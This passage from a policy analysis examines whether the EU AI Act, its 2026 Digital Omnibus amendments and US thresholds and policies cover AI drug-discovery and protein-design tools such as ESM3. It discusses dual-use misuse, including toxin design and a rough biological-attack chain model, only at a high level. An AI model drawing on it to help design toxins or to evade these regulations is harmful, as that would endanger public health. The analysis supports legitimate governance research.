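The case for excluding drug discovery rests on the checks that come later, although only the EMA comes close to making that argument explicitly. A weak discovery model produces weak candidates, and the developer pays for them, as Insilico did when it had to redesign its early compounds. The remaining candidates still face animal studies and the FDA's review before anyone takes a dose, and these checks are the same whether software proposed the compound or someone found it in a soil sample.

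This is a good argument where patients and trial participants are concerned, but it has gaps. Later tests cannot recover a good drug that a bad model rejected, and nobody will count the patients it would have helped. A model trained mostly on data from one population may favour compounds that suit that population, and trials will reveal this only if they enrol enough other people. These are reasons for developers to take care, but not strong reasons for a regulator to inspect discovery software, because human chemists also discard good compounds and inherit skewed data.

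Deliberate misuse is a separate problem for the argument, because a person who intends harm never submits the compound for testing. The EMA's criterion also assumes that the danger comes from software performing badly, but misuse harms people other than the developer, and does so when the software performs well.

The FDA's notion of model risk has the same limit. The agency defines it as the chance that a model's output leads to a wrong decision with bad results, and "not risk intrinsic to the model". Someone who generates a toxic molecule for its own sake is not seeking a decision from the FDA, so the model's output cannot lead to a wrong one. If the guidance had existed at the time, the 2022 demonstration would have received no risk score, rather than a low one.

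Extending the FDA's framework back into discovery would not fix this and would only add paperwork for thousands of compounds that never leave a laboratory. Medicines regulators are also an odd choice for the job, since their expertise is in whether drugs are safe and work. A drawback of the current arrangement, though, is that a company might hear nothing about misuse from outsiders until it approaches a regulator about a particular drug.

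The US definition of a drug includes articles, other than food, "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body", so a poison might fit it. Using the statute to police weapons as unapproved drugs would be strange, and it would still cover only the substance, after somebody had made it.

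## The EU AI Act's high-risk list

Medicines law applies only once there is a substance to regulate, whereas the EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) applies to software directly, so it is a more likely source of rules on molecular design tools. The Act entered into force in August 2024 and sorts AI systems by the risk they pose to health, safety and fundamental rights. It bans a few practices and sets its strictest requirements for high-risk systems. The provider of such a system, meaning whoever develops it and supplies or uses it under their own name, must manage its risks, check the quality of its training data, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it.

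### Two routes into the class

Under Article 6, an AI system can be high-risk because of its connection to a product that EU safety law already regulates, or because its use is on a list of sensitive uses. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces the current wording from the official text of July 2026.

Under the product route, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of the safety laws in Annex I of the Act, or a safety component of such a product, and that law requires an independent body to assess the product before it goes on sale. Annex I contains 20 laws, according to *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. They cover products such as toys, lifts, cars, aircraft and medical devices, but not medicines. Software that helps to invent a drug therefore cannot count as high-risk as part of that drug.

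The tool also cannot enter the list as a medical device in its own right, because device law does not cover it. Of the three uses of a liver-toxicity model described earlier, only the hospital dosing software would be high-risk by this route, because it is a device dangerous enough to need outside assessment.

A safety component is any part that has a safety function, or whose "failure or malfunctioning" endangers people or property. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of AI that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. Such AI counts as a safety component if a fault in it could lead to carbon monoxide or a fire, even though the provider's stated aim is to save energy. But this test still requires a product and a fault, and software that proposes a toxic structure because its user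 wanted one has worked correctly.

The other route runs through Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas:

| Area | Examples of listed uses |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people at a distance, recognising emotions |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity |
| Education and training | Deciding admissions, evaluating learning, detecting cheating in tests |
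| Employment | Filtering job applications, monitoring staff |
| Essential services and benefits | Deciding who gets public healthcare or benefits, scoring credit, pricing health insurance, triaging emergency patients |
| Law enforcement | Evaluating evidence, estimating the risk that someone will reoffend |
| Migration, asylum and border control | Examining asylum applications, assessing the risk a traveller poses |
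| Justice and democratic processes | Helping judges research and apply the law, influencing how people vote |

None of the entries mentions drug discovery, molecular design or biosecurity, so a program that designs toxins is not high-risk under the list. Health comes up only where software helps to decide something about a particular person, such as whether a patient gets treated first. The entry on borders is probably the nearest to biosecurity. It includes assessing a "health risk" posed by someone entering a member state, which could cover a program that estimates whether a traveller carries an infection.

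Article 6 also exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform only a narrow procedural task. A provider who relies on this exception must write down the reasons and register the system. The exception can only remove systems from the high-risk class. A molecule design tool is not on the list, so its maker has nothing to write down or register, and regulators get no record that the tool exists.

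### Who can add to the list

The Commission can amend Annex III through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of member state governments objects within three months. Article 7 lets it add or modify uses only if the systems are intended for an area already in Annex III and pose at least as great a risk as the systems already listed there.

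The Commission cannot add a ninth area to the high-risk list by itself. It could add a new kind of recruitment software under employment, but it could not add an area for the life sciences. The existing areas are also so far from chemistry and biology that reading them broadly would do little to bring in tools that design molecules.

Some of the criteria the Commission must consider when it judges risk would fit a dangerous molecule design tool well, including how many people the harm could affect, whether it could be reversed, and whether there are already significant concerns about it. But the Commission can add a use to the high-risk list only if it also falls within one of the areas already listed, and molecule design does not, however great the risk.

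Adding a new area to Annex III would require an amendment to the Act, which the Commission can propose and the Parliament and Council must adopt. The same is broadly true of Annex I. The Commission describes it as exhaustive and explains that products can join it only if lawmakers widen one of the listed safety laws or add another law. Lawmakers did amend the Act in July 2026, but they left Article 7 and Annex III unchanged.

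### The research exemptions, phrase by phrase

The high-risk list matters only if the Act applies to the tool. Article 2(6) exempts AI made for research, and Article 2(8) exempts research on AI. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the July amendments changed neither paragraph.

The important phrases in Article 2(6) are these:

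- "AI systems or AI models": the exemption covers the finished software and the model inside it, so it can also remove the separate duties on general-purpose AI models.
- "Including their output": a molecule that an exempt tool proposes does not bring the Act back into play when somebody takes it to a laboratory.
- "Specifically developed": the developer must have made the system for research. A general chatbot that a chemist happens to use does not qualify.
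- "Put into service": the Act defines this as supplying a system for first use directly to the organisation that will use it, or for the provider's own use. Article 2(6) does not mention placing on the market, the Act's term for first supplying a system commercially in the EU.
- "Sole purpose": a single additional purpose is enough to lose the exemption.
- "Scientific research and development": the Act has no definition of this, and the drug industry gets a good deal of use out of the last two words.

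Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development "regarding" AI systems or models before their developers put them on the market or into service. The activity has to be about the AI itself, so building and testing a new molecule generator qualifies, but using the finished generator to look for a drug does not. The exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. *EU AI Act research exemptions under scrutiny*, an article in the health trade press, lists ways a developer might try to get round that limit, such as deploying a system offshore or feeding live data into a simulation. These workarounds are more useful for software that deals with patients than for a molecule generator, which doesn't.

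The research exemption is meant to support innovation, respect the freedom of science and avoid undermining research, according to *Recital 25* on AI Act Explorer. A recital guides how courts read a law but creates no duties. Under Recital 25, any other AI system used for research stays subject to the Act, and all research should follow recognised ethical and professional standards. Urbina's team could find no such standards for molecular design, which weakens that last request in this field.

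### How far the exemptions reach

A drug company that builds a generator for its own chemists has the best claim to be exempt. Bouvy, a lawyer at Taylor Wessing, reaches that conclusion for a discovery system that an organisation develops internally without patient data. EFPIA argues more broadly, in a position summarised in Inside Privacy's *EFPIA issues statement on application of the AI Act*, that AI tools for developing medicines qualify generally because research and development is their only use.

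According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, EFPIA relies on Articles 2(6) and 2(8) and on the recital. The argument from Article 2(6) is reasonable for in-house tools, although one could question whether commercial drug development is "scientific" in the recital's sense. Article 2(8) gives much less support because it stops applying once a company puts the generator into service, which happens when its chemists start using it for real projects.

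The exemption is less clear for a tool that a software firm sells to drug companies. The Act often pairs "placed on the market" with "put into service", as in Article 2(8), but Article 2(6) uses only the second phrase, and the omission may be deliberate. On this reading, a firm that sells its generator commercially is outside the exemption even if every customer uses it for research. The opposing reading is that selling directly to a drug company counts as putting the tool into service under the Act's own definition, and that the tool's purpose decides the matter. The recital's emphasis on protecting research favours the industry, while the wording slightly favours the stricter reading, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

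It is also unclear whether developers of openly published models have placed anything on the market. The Act's definition requires a commercial activity but includes free supply. A university laboratory that posts its code for other scientists can argue that it is not engaged in commerce, but a company that gives away a model to attract customers would struggle to make that argument. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that the drafters did not account for researchers who publish their work on platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face alongside a paper, and proposes changes to give them more legal certainty.

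This uncertainty has limited consequences for a design tool, because Article 2(12) separately exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk, fall under one of the bans or are subject to the Act's transparency rules. An open molecule generator outside these three categories may not need the research exemption. However, Article 2(12) applies to systems, and the Act treats general-purpose models separately.

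A company can also change a research model's purpose after release, for example by selling a laboratory toxicity model to hospitals for setting doses. Research is then no longer the model's sole purpose, and under Article 25 the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on all the duties of that role. The original developer must cooperate by sharing technical documentation and known limitations, unless it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

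Someone who uses the same model to look for poisons changes its purpose even more drastically. But Article 25 covers a change of purpose only if the new purpose is high-risk, and Annex III does not list designing poisons.

The dispute over research exemptions therefore matters less for the high-risk rules than the attention it gets from lawyers would suggest. A tool that loses the exemption could fall under Article 6, but it would not be high-risk, because neither of the two annexes that Article 6 relies on covers it. EFPIA makes this point as its fallback, and it is a better argument than the one about the exemption because it depends on the contents of the annexes and not on a contested phrase. The provider of such a tool would still have lighter duties, such as taking measures to support its staff's understanding of AI. Lawmakers softened that duty in July, so that no employer has to guarantee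 any particular level of knowledge.

### The Commission's draft guidelines

Article 6 required the Commission to publish guidelines on classification, with practical examples, by 2 February 2026. It missed the deadline and published a draft on 19 May. The consultation on the draft was extended from 23 June to 23 July, and the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high-risk classification 2026* (2026), a compliance vendor's guide. In September the Commission's help pages for the Act still referred to the draft. The final guidelines will not be binding, but national authorities will probably start from them.

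The draft makes it harder for a provider to choose its own classification through careful wording. Intended purpose depends on everything the provider puts out, including instructions, contracts, sales material and technical documents, so an exclusion in the terms of service will not help if the advertising contradicts it. If a provider presents a system as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission will treat those uses as part of its intended purpose, particularly when they are feasible and foreseeable.

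A firm could not, for example, label a toxicity model "for research only" and then promote it to hospitals for choosing doses. This sensible rule makes the stated purpose harder to manipulate than it first appears. But foreseeable uses count only if they would be high-risk. A use that appears in neither annex, such as designing a toxin, does not count, however obvious it is.

The draft also distinguishes intended purpose from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the Act defines as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. Under Article 9, the provider of a high-risk system must assess the risks of foreseeable misuse as well as those of intended use. Much as in device law, this duty applies only once the system counts as high-risk.

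### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The amending law of July 2026 is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It entered into force on 27 July. Its main effect on the high-risk class is delay:

| Route into the class | Original start of duties | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex I products, including medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

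Lawmakers said they delayed the high-risk requirements because the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were late, and so were the national authorities meant to supervise them. No provider in the EU has to meet the requirements yet, whether or not its system is on the list.

Providers of systems that reach the market before the new dates have to comply only if they later make significant changes to the design, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such changes. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that the relevant date is when a system's first unit lawfully went on the market. A company can therefore go on selling identical copies after the deadline.

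Medical devices stayed in the high-risk class after a long argument. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026) reports that AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is subject to both the AI Act and device law if it needs outside assessment. Lawmakers moved machinery to a part of Annex I where most of the Act does not apply directly and the machinery rules will take over its requirements. The *AI Digital Health Newsletter* (2026) from MedTech Europe, the medical technology industry's trade body, notes that the sector did not get the same treatment and still faces parallel requirements.

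By August 2027 the Commission must specify where device law, or another listed safety law, already protects people at least as well as the AI Act does, and it may then limit the overlapping duties. The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component. A component has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but it can still count as a safety component if a fault in it would be dangerous.

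All this matters a great deal to a company selling dosing software, but it doesn't bring a molecule generator any closer to the high-risk class, and the narrower definition moves the generator further away.

### Whether design tools escape the class

The evidence mostly suggests that the EU did not create the high-risk class to cover design tools, so it is misleading to say they escape it. The high-risk rules come from product safety law, where a maker declares what a product is for and then has to show that it is safe for that purpose. In the recitals to the Omnibus, the EU lists the risks that the requirements address: bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy and robustness, attacks on the system by third parties, and a lack of transparency. The list does not include the risk that a user asks for something harmful and gets it.

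The high-risk requirements would also suit molecule generators poorly. Better training data, greater accuracy and clearer instructions protect job applicants from being wrongly rejected by software. The same requirements would mostly make a molecule generator work better, including for people who want to misuse it. The duty to assess foreseeable misuse would help, but lawmakers could impose that duty alone, without classifying drug discovery software as high-risk.

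The Act also leaves out some of the people whose misuse would be most worrying. It does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a state weapons programme would fall outside it even if Annex III listed molecular design. It also places no duties as users on private individuals who use AI for purely personal, non-professional reasons. The provider could still have duties in that case, which is a reason to put safeguards on the tool rather than on its users.

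The EU AI Act's stated aims include a high level of protection for health and safety, and it defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, with no mention of intent. By that definition, a tool that can propose toxins carries some risk, whatever purpose its maker states. A lawmaker who took the definition seriously might well have wanted a broader high-risk list.

The Omnibus shows that lawmakers can write a rule about misuse when they choose to. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems made for that purpose. Regardless of the purpose a provider declares, it also covers systems for which such output is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and which lack reasonable and adequate safeguards, taking foreseeable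 misuse into account.

Copying that approach for molecular design would be hard because nobody can tell whether a new molecule is toxic by looking at it, the way anyone can see what an image shows. A rule on foreseeable misuse would have to depend on toxicity predictions, which drug developers have legitimate reasons to make every day. The drafters of the image ban could name the forbidden output in a sentence, but a workable version for molecules would need either a list of forbidden results, which would miss new ones, or a judgement about how capable a tool is.

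## ESM3 and the rules for the most capable AI models

Within the AI Act, only the rules on general-purpose models depend on what a model can do and how much computing went into it, and a developer cannot avoid them just by declaring a harmless purpose. These rules are therefore the most likely exception to the pattern so far, in which the law does not regulate the design step. The best test case is ESM3, a protein model that is one of the largest biological models published. Several people have analyzed whether the rules apply to it.

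### What ESM3 generates

EvolutionaryScale, an American start-up, released ESM3 in June 2024. The model resembles the ones behind chatbots but is trained on proteins instead of text. Its developers converted the sequences, three-dimensional structures and known functions of 2.78 billion natural proteins into tokens, the small units that language models process (Hayes, Rao and colleagues, 2024, *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*). They then hid a random selection of the tokens and trained the model to fill the gaps. Because any part could be hidden in training, a user can supply whichever part of a protein matters to them, such as the positions of a few atoms and a keyword for the protein's function, and the model proposes the rest.

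EvolutionaryScale's announcement, *ESM3*, describes a test with green fluorescent protein, which makes some jellyfish glow and which biologists use to see proteins inside cells. Researchers gave the model the structure of a few amino acids from the protein's core, then made and tested 96 of its designs. One that was unlike any known protein glowed, but 50 times more dimly than natural versions, and it took a week to mature instead of less than a day. Starting from that design, the model generated 96 more, and several were about as bright as natural ones. The brightest differs from its nearest known relative at 96 of its 229 positions, a difference that the company estimates would take natural evolution more than 500 million years to produce. The team still needed two rounds of laboratory work, and this protein is unusually easy to test because working designs glow.

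ESM3 comes in three sizes. Hayes (2025), in the supplement to the version that the journal *Science* published under the same title, gives the training compute of each, meaning the number of arithmetic operations used to train it:

| Version | Parameters | Training compute | How people got access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (open) | 1.4 billion | 2.7 × 10²¹ | Free download for research |
| Medium | 7.7 billion | 2.47 × 10²² | Requests to the company's servers |
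| Large | 98.5 billion | 1.07 × 10²⁴ | Requests to the company's servers |

These figures fit a common rule of thumb that training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) per token processed. For the small version, 6 × 1.4 billion parameters × 320 billion tokens comes to 2.7 × 10²¹ operations. The large version took about 400 times as many. Biohub, a non-profit research organisation, now carries the announcement on its site, and its *ESM3* page offers the model through Biohub's servers, as a download and through Amazon's cloud.

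### The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models

Article 3 of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into a variety of other systems. The basic duties mostly concern information rather than misuse, because companies that build products on such models need to know what they are building on. The provider must document the model, inform those companies, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models can skip most of the documentation, but they still need the copyright policy and the summary.

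"Significant generality" is too vague for a developer to check, so the Commission adopted a test in July 2025. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model probably counts if it meets two conditions:

- Its training compute is greater than 10²³ operations.
- It can generate language, as text or audio, or can turn text into images or video.

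The Commission calls this an indicative criterion and allows exceptions both ways. A model that only transcribes speech does not count, even if it was trained with 10²⁴ operations, because it does one narrow job. A model that misses the criterion can still "exceptionally" count if it is general enough. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

The duties relevant to biosecurity apply to a smaller class of models, general-purpose models with systemic risk. Their providers must test them, including by trying to provoke bad behaviour, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes reasonably foreseeable harm to public health and public security.

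A model enters this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes that they do if training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will exceed that threshold. It can argue that the model is less capable than its compute suggests, but it cannot avoid the classification by citing safeguards, because the Commission considers that a model with strong safeguards still poses the risk.

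The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Recital 111 calls for an overall assessment that includes the size and quality of the training data, the number of users, the kinds of input and output, and the tools the model can use. Annex XIII lists all the criteria and gives "biological sequences" as an example of a type of input or output. But the Commission can designate only models that already count as general-purpose.

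Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules by evaluating models, restricting their access to the market and fining providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models, sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, a lawyer, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that providers of models that reached the EU market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. If the rules did apply to ESM3, its provider would probably have until then too.

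### What the Code of Practice asks

A provider can show that it meets these duties by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Its chapter on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk. Signatories must always assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, along with the risks of loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must test their models for these risks, put safeguards in place, decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable and report to the AI Office when they release a model.

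The Code treats two kinds of biological danger as systemic. A model might let more people attempt an attack, or it might make an attack or an accident more destructive. Hopkins (2025), a health security adviser at Johns Hopkins University, argues in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law* that chatbots mostly add to the first danger and that only biological models add much to the second. If that is right, the second danger comes mainly from models whose makers are not required to follow the Code.

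### The case for covering ESM3

The fullest legal analysis, *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, May 2026), argues that the law ought to cover ESM3 but concludes that it doesn't.

One analysis models a biological attack as a chain of seven steps, from intention to release, and judges that ESM3 could make four of them easier. An attacker has to get through every step, so small improvements multiply. If each step had, for illustration, a 50% chance of success, the whole chain would succeed about 0.8% of the time. Raising four of the steps to 60% would roughly double that, to about 1.6%.

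The arithmetic is sound, but the inputs are guesses. Qureshi and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings are subjective and have not been validated by experiment, and that their framework combines practical obstacles, such as materials and laboratory access, into a single step. Of the ratings for the four steps, the one for building the agent is the hardest to believe, because the National Academies committee found that design tools do not necessarily make their results easier to build. The paper also cites a 2025 assessment by Peppin and colleagues, who thought current biological tools were unlikely to add much to real-world risk.

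Coverage does not require proof of danger, though. Article 55 requires the provider of a systemic-risk model to assess how dangerous it is, and a realistic possibility of serious harm seems a fair reason to require this. The recitals also support Qureshi and colleagues. Recital 110 lists chemical and biological risks among the systemic ones and mentions lower barriers to weapons development, so lawmakers plainly had this kind of harm in mind.

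### Why ESM3 seems to fall outside

ESM3 clearly meets the part of the definition that concerns integration into other systems, since laboratories already feed its designs into screening software. Whether it is general enough is less clear. Recital 98 favours coverage, because models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data "should be considered to display significant generality", and even the smallest ESM3 has 1.4 billion. Recital 99 points the other way, because its examples of flexible models produce text, audio, images or video. The Act leaves open whether a model can be general within a single subject. ESM3 designs proteins, predicts their structures and annotates their functions, which might count as several distinct tasks or as aspects of one task.

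The Act leaves open whether its rules for the most capable AI models cover ESM3, but the Commission's guidelines mostly settle the question. ESM3 does not generate language in the ordinary sense. The Commission chose language because models trained to generate it can use it "to communicate, store knowledge, and reason", and it thinks no other kind of output gives models such a wide range of abilities. Its examples of models outside the rules include one that only models weather patterns or physical systems, which is close to a model of proteins.

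Qureshi and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they write that ESM3 receives no human language at any stage. Its function keywords come from written descriptions of proteins, and Hayes's supplement gives a vocabulary of 68,103 of them. But technical labels are very different from conversation, and the Commission would be unlikely to change its answer because of them.

The paper also contains a more serious mistake. It gives the largest version's figure, 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations, for the smallest ESM3 and concludes that every version passes the compute test. By the supplement's figures, only the largest does, while the open version falls short by a factor of 37 and the medium one by a factor of four.

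Qureshi and colleagues analysed the open version of ESM3 because a malicious user could copy and run it most easily. That version meets neither part of the Commission's criterion, so removing the language requirement alone would not be enough for it to qualify. Its developer had also filtered its training data as a precaution, which weakens the paper's assumption that the three versions have essentially the same capabilities.

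Recital 98 of the AI Act still supports the argument that ESM3 is a general-purpose model, since the open version has more than a billion parameters. The Commission chose 10²³ floating-point operations as the typical compute for a model of that size trained on a lot of data. Protein models don't fit that assumption, because there is much less protein data than text. By the rule of thumb, the small ESM3 would have had to process about 12 trillion tokens to reach 10²³, which is about 15 passes through the entire ESM3 dataset of 771 billion unique tokens.

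The Commission's first draft used a lower figure, 10²², according to the law firm Orrick's comparison of the two texts, *EU Commission* (2025). The medium ESM3 would have met that half of the test. The Commission explained in a footnote that it raised the figure because the smaller models among its examples came from academic groups and research non-profits, which it did not regard as typical of what the Act should regulate. Much of biological AI also comes from academic groups and research non-profits.

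### Two ways to read the guidelines more broadly

Hopkins thinks the Commission could bring the largest ESM3 model under these rules without changing the law. She suggests, for example, interpreting "language" to include biological sequences. The criterion does not specify human language, and the phrase "natural language" appears only in examples. ESM3 reads and writes strings of amino acids, and she argues that different combinations of them carry meaning much as words do.

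Treating protein sequences as a language is ingenious but hard to reconcile with the Commission's reasons. A protein sequence stores information, but a model cannot use one to explain anything. If every structured string of symbols were a language, the language requirement would exclude very little, and including it would have been pointless.

Her other suggestion relies on the exception for models that don't meet the criterion but are still general. This is the better route because it doesn't require treating proteins as language, and it returns to the words of the Act, where a court would also start. Hopkins adds that biological models combine well, since one model's output can serve as another's input, and that this flexibility is itself a kind of generality. That argument is too broad, because the same is true of a lot of narrow software.

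She would rather have the Commission publish guidance for biological models as a group than decide model by model. Case-by-case decisions could be uneven, and a developer that reasonably concludes its model falls outside the Act will never ask for one. She answers the objection that this would stifle research by arguing that only the most powerful models would face the strict duties and that the research exemption would still protect academic work.

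### The best argument for a narrow definition

The Commission defends the narrow test mostly on practical grounds. Many developers have to work out whether the rules apply to them, and no list of abilities could cover everything a general model might do. Compute is a single number that developers can estimate before training starts. The Commission concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy and may change its approach.

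The purpose of the basic duties is also a good argument against calling ESM3 general-purpose. These duties exist because thousands of companies build on models like the ones behind chatbots and cannot see inside them. A protein model has fewer and more expert users, and a copyright policy and a summary of training content would do almost nothing to stop a laboratory or a lone chemist from misusing one. Calling ESM3 general-purpose would therefore impose ill-fitting duties in order to reach the useful ones in the systemic-risk class, and a model trained with less than 10²⁵ operations would still need a separate designation before those applied.

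This argument is convincing for the first tier, since a protein model should not have to follow rules written for chatbots. It is much less convincing for the second, because it gives no reason to exempt a powerful biological model from risk assessment. Annex XIII also mentions biological sequences, which is hard to explain if lawmakers meant to cover only chatbots.

Halstead expected in 2024 that models combining language with biological design would qualify as general-purpose, and this seems right. An AI agent that chooses and runs biological tools for its user is normally a language model, so its provider may well have to assess biological risk, even though, oddly, the provider of the specialised tool it runs does not.

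### Four remedies

Qureshi and colleagues propose four changes, which the EU could combine:

- **Designate ESM3.** The Commission would interpret "generality" broadly, treat ESM3 as general-purpose, and then use its power to designate a model below 10²⁵ operations. This is the quickest option. EvolutionaryScale or its successor could contest the decision, and the reasoning would have to survive the Commission's own published guidelines.
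- **Revise the guidelines.** The Commission would drop the language requirement, make an exception to it, or add a test for models that perform many distinct tasks within one field. It can do this alone, because the guidelines are only its interpretation.
- **Amend the Act.** Lawmakers would allow designation of any model that meets the Annex XIII criteria, whether or not it is general-purpose.
- **Use other laws.** Candidates include the EU's export controls on dual-use goods, which the authors say do not currently list biological model weights, and the proposed European Biotech Act.

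The authors prefer designation together with revised guidelines. Given the compute figures, just removing the word "language" from the guidelines would miss the open version, so the revision would need to include a test of tasks within a field. Amendment is slow, but it is the cleanest of the four options because it would require biological risk assessments for models that might pose such a risk, with no argument about whether they are general.

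A designation might also be less effective for a model that is already public, because the provider could restrict access to the versions on its own servers but could not recall copies of the open weights.

### American thresholds

The United States briefly had a rule that fitted ESM3 much better. President Biden's executive order on AI, from October 2023, required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained "primarily on biological sequence data", the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. Developers had to describe their plans and how they handled risk, including any testing for dangerous capabilities and any protection against theft. The order did not forbid releasing models.

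As of August 2024, Halstead counted three publicly known models, including ESM3, that appeared to exceed the biological threshold, although he thought the rule might in practice apply to only one. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the government had little time to learn whether the reports were useful.

State laws have since become the main American rules for powerful models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same figure. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), large developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. In New York, large developers are those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

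This is how ESM3 compares:

| Rule | Compute threshold | Largest ESM3 (1.07 × 10²⁴) | Open ESM3 (2.7 × 10²¹) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, biological models (revoked) | 10²³ | Above, by a factor of 11 | Below, by a factor of 37 |
| EU guidelines, general-purpose models | 10²³, plus language, image or video generation | Above, by a factor of 11 | Below, by a factor of 37 |
| AI Act, presumed systemic risk | 10²⁵ | Below, by a factor of 9 | Below, by a factor of 3,700 |
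| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Below, by a factor of 93 | Below, by a factor of 37,000 |

Illinois's SB 315, a similar law signed in July 2026, is the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). It would cover ESM3 only if its threshold were about one-hundredth of the other two states' thresholds, which is very unlikely in a law written for the largest companies.

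The gap would remain even if biological models grew much larger. A model trained on the same 1.8 trillion tokens as the largest ESM3 would need more than 900 billion parameters to pass 10²⁵ operations, and more than nine trillion to pass 10²⁶. If a model did pass 10²⁶, the revenue condition would still excuse most biology start-ups and all university laboratories from the heavier duties. SB 53 also requires a foundation model to be designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks, so California would face the same question as Europe about whether a biological model is general enough to be covered.

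SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with making biological weapons. But like the Code of Practice, the law focuses on the largest general models.

### Why compute is a poor measure for biological models

Regulators use compute as a measure of capability because chatbots trained with more of it are reliably more capable. Halstead considered it an open question whether the same is true of biological tools, which differ from each other far more than chatbots do.

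ESM3 offers some evidence both ways. Hayes's supplement reports a computer-scored test in which models had to design proteins around specified binding sites, with 128 attempts at each:

| Model | Share of sites solved |
|---|---|
| Small ESM3, before fine-tuning | 15% |
| Large ESM3, before fine-tuning | 27% |
| Small ESM3, after fine-tuning | 19% |
| Large ESM3, after fine-tuning | 66% |
| RFdiffusion | 48% |

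Larger ESM3 models clearly did better, especially after fine-tuning, a shorter round of extra training in which the developers showed the models better and worse designs. But before fine-tuning, the large model scored only 27%, compared with 15% for the small one, despite using roughly 1,600 times as much compute. Fine-tuning then more than doubled the large model's score. RFdiffusion, a much smaller protein generator from David Baker's laboratory, beat every version except the fine-tuned large one, so a regulator who ranked these models by compute would have put some of them in the wrong order.

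That test measures only skill at an ordinary design task, but danger depends more on what a model has learned. A small model trained on the kind of virus data that the National Academies committee wanted officials to watch for could be more worrying than a huge one trained on proteins in general. A compute threshold low enough to cover such a model, or the desktop software from the 2022 demonstration, would also cover a large part of academic biology. If the threshold stays at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶, it covers none of the tools discussed here.

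As Halstead notes, falling compute costs and better algorithms also let more groups build strong biological tools, so a fixed compute threshold becomes less informative over time. The Commission can adjust the AI Act's 10²⁵ threshold and add other benchmarks, but this affects only models that already count as general-purpose.

An alternative is to test what each model can do, as Article 55 requires of systemic-risk providers. Testers who try to get weapons advice out of a chatbot are usually checking whether it repeats what experts already know, but doing the same with a biological model might produce a new dangerous design. The government assessments that Halstead wanted would therefore rely on the published literature, and he thought they should stay confidential.

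## The US policy of July 2026 on high-risk life sciences research

The US government funds research by many builders of biological models and can attach conditions to the money, regardless of how much compute they use. Since July 2026, one condition has been a ban on dangerous gain-of-function research (DGOF), meaning research that makes a biological agent more dangerous in one of seven listed ways. A short clause in the same policy leaves computer-only work mostly unrestricted.

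### From a list of agents to a list of outcomes

In 2012 a federal policy introduced the category of dual-use research of concern (DURC), life sciences research that people could readily misuse to cause serious harm. It applied to 15 agents and toxins and seven kinds of experimental effect, and it required federal agencies to look for such work among the projects they funded. A 2014 policy required universities to evaluate the projects their scientists flagged or risk losing federal money, according to the Washington Examiner's *US issues new rules for university germ research*. Officials had recently checked a few hundred projects on the 15 agents and found that only a handful needed special attention.

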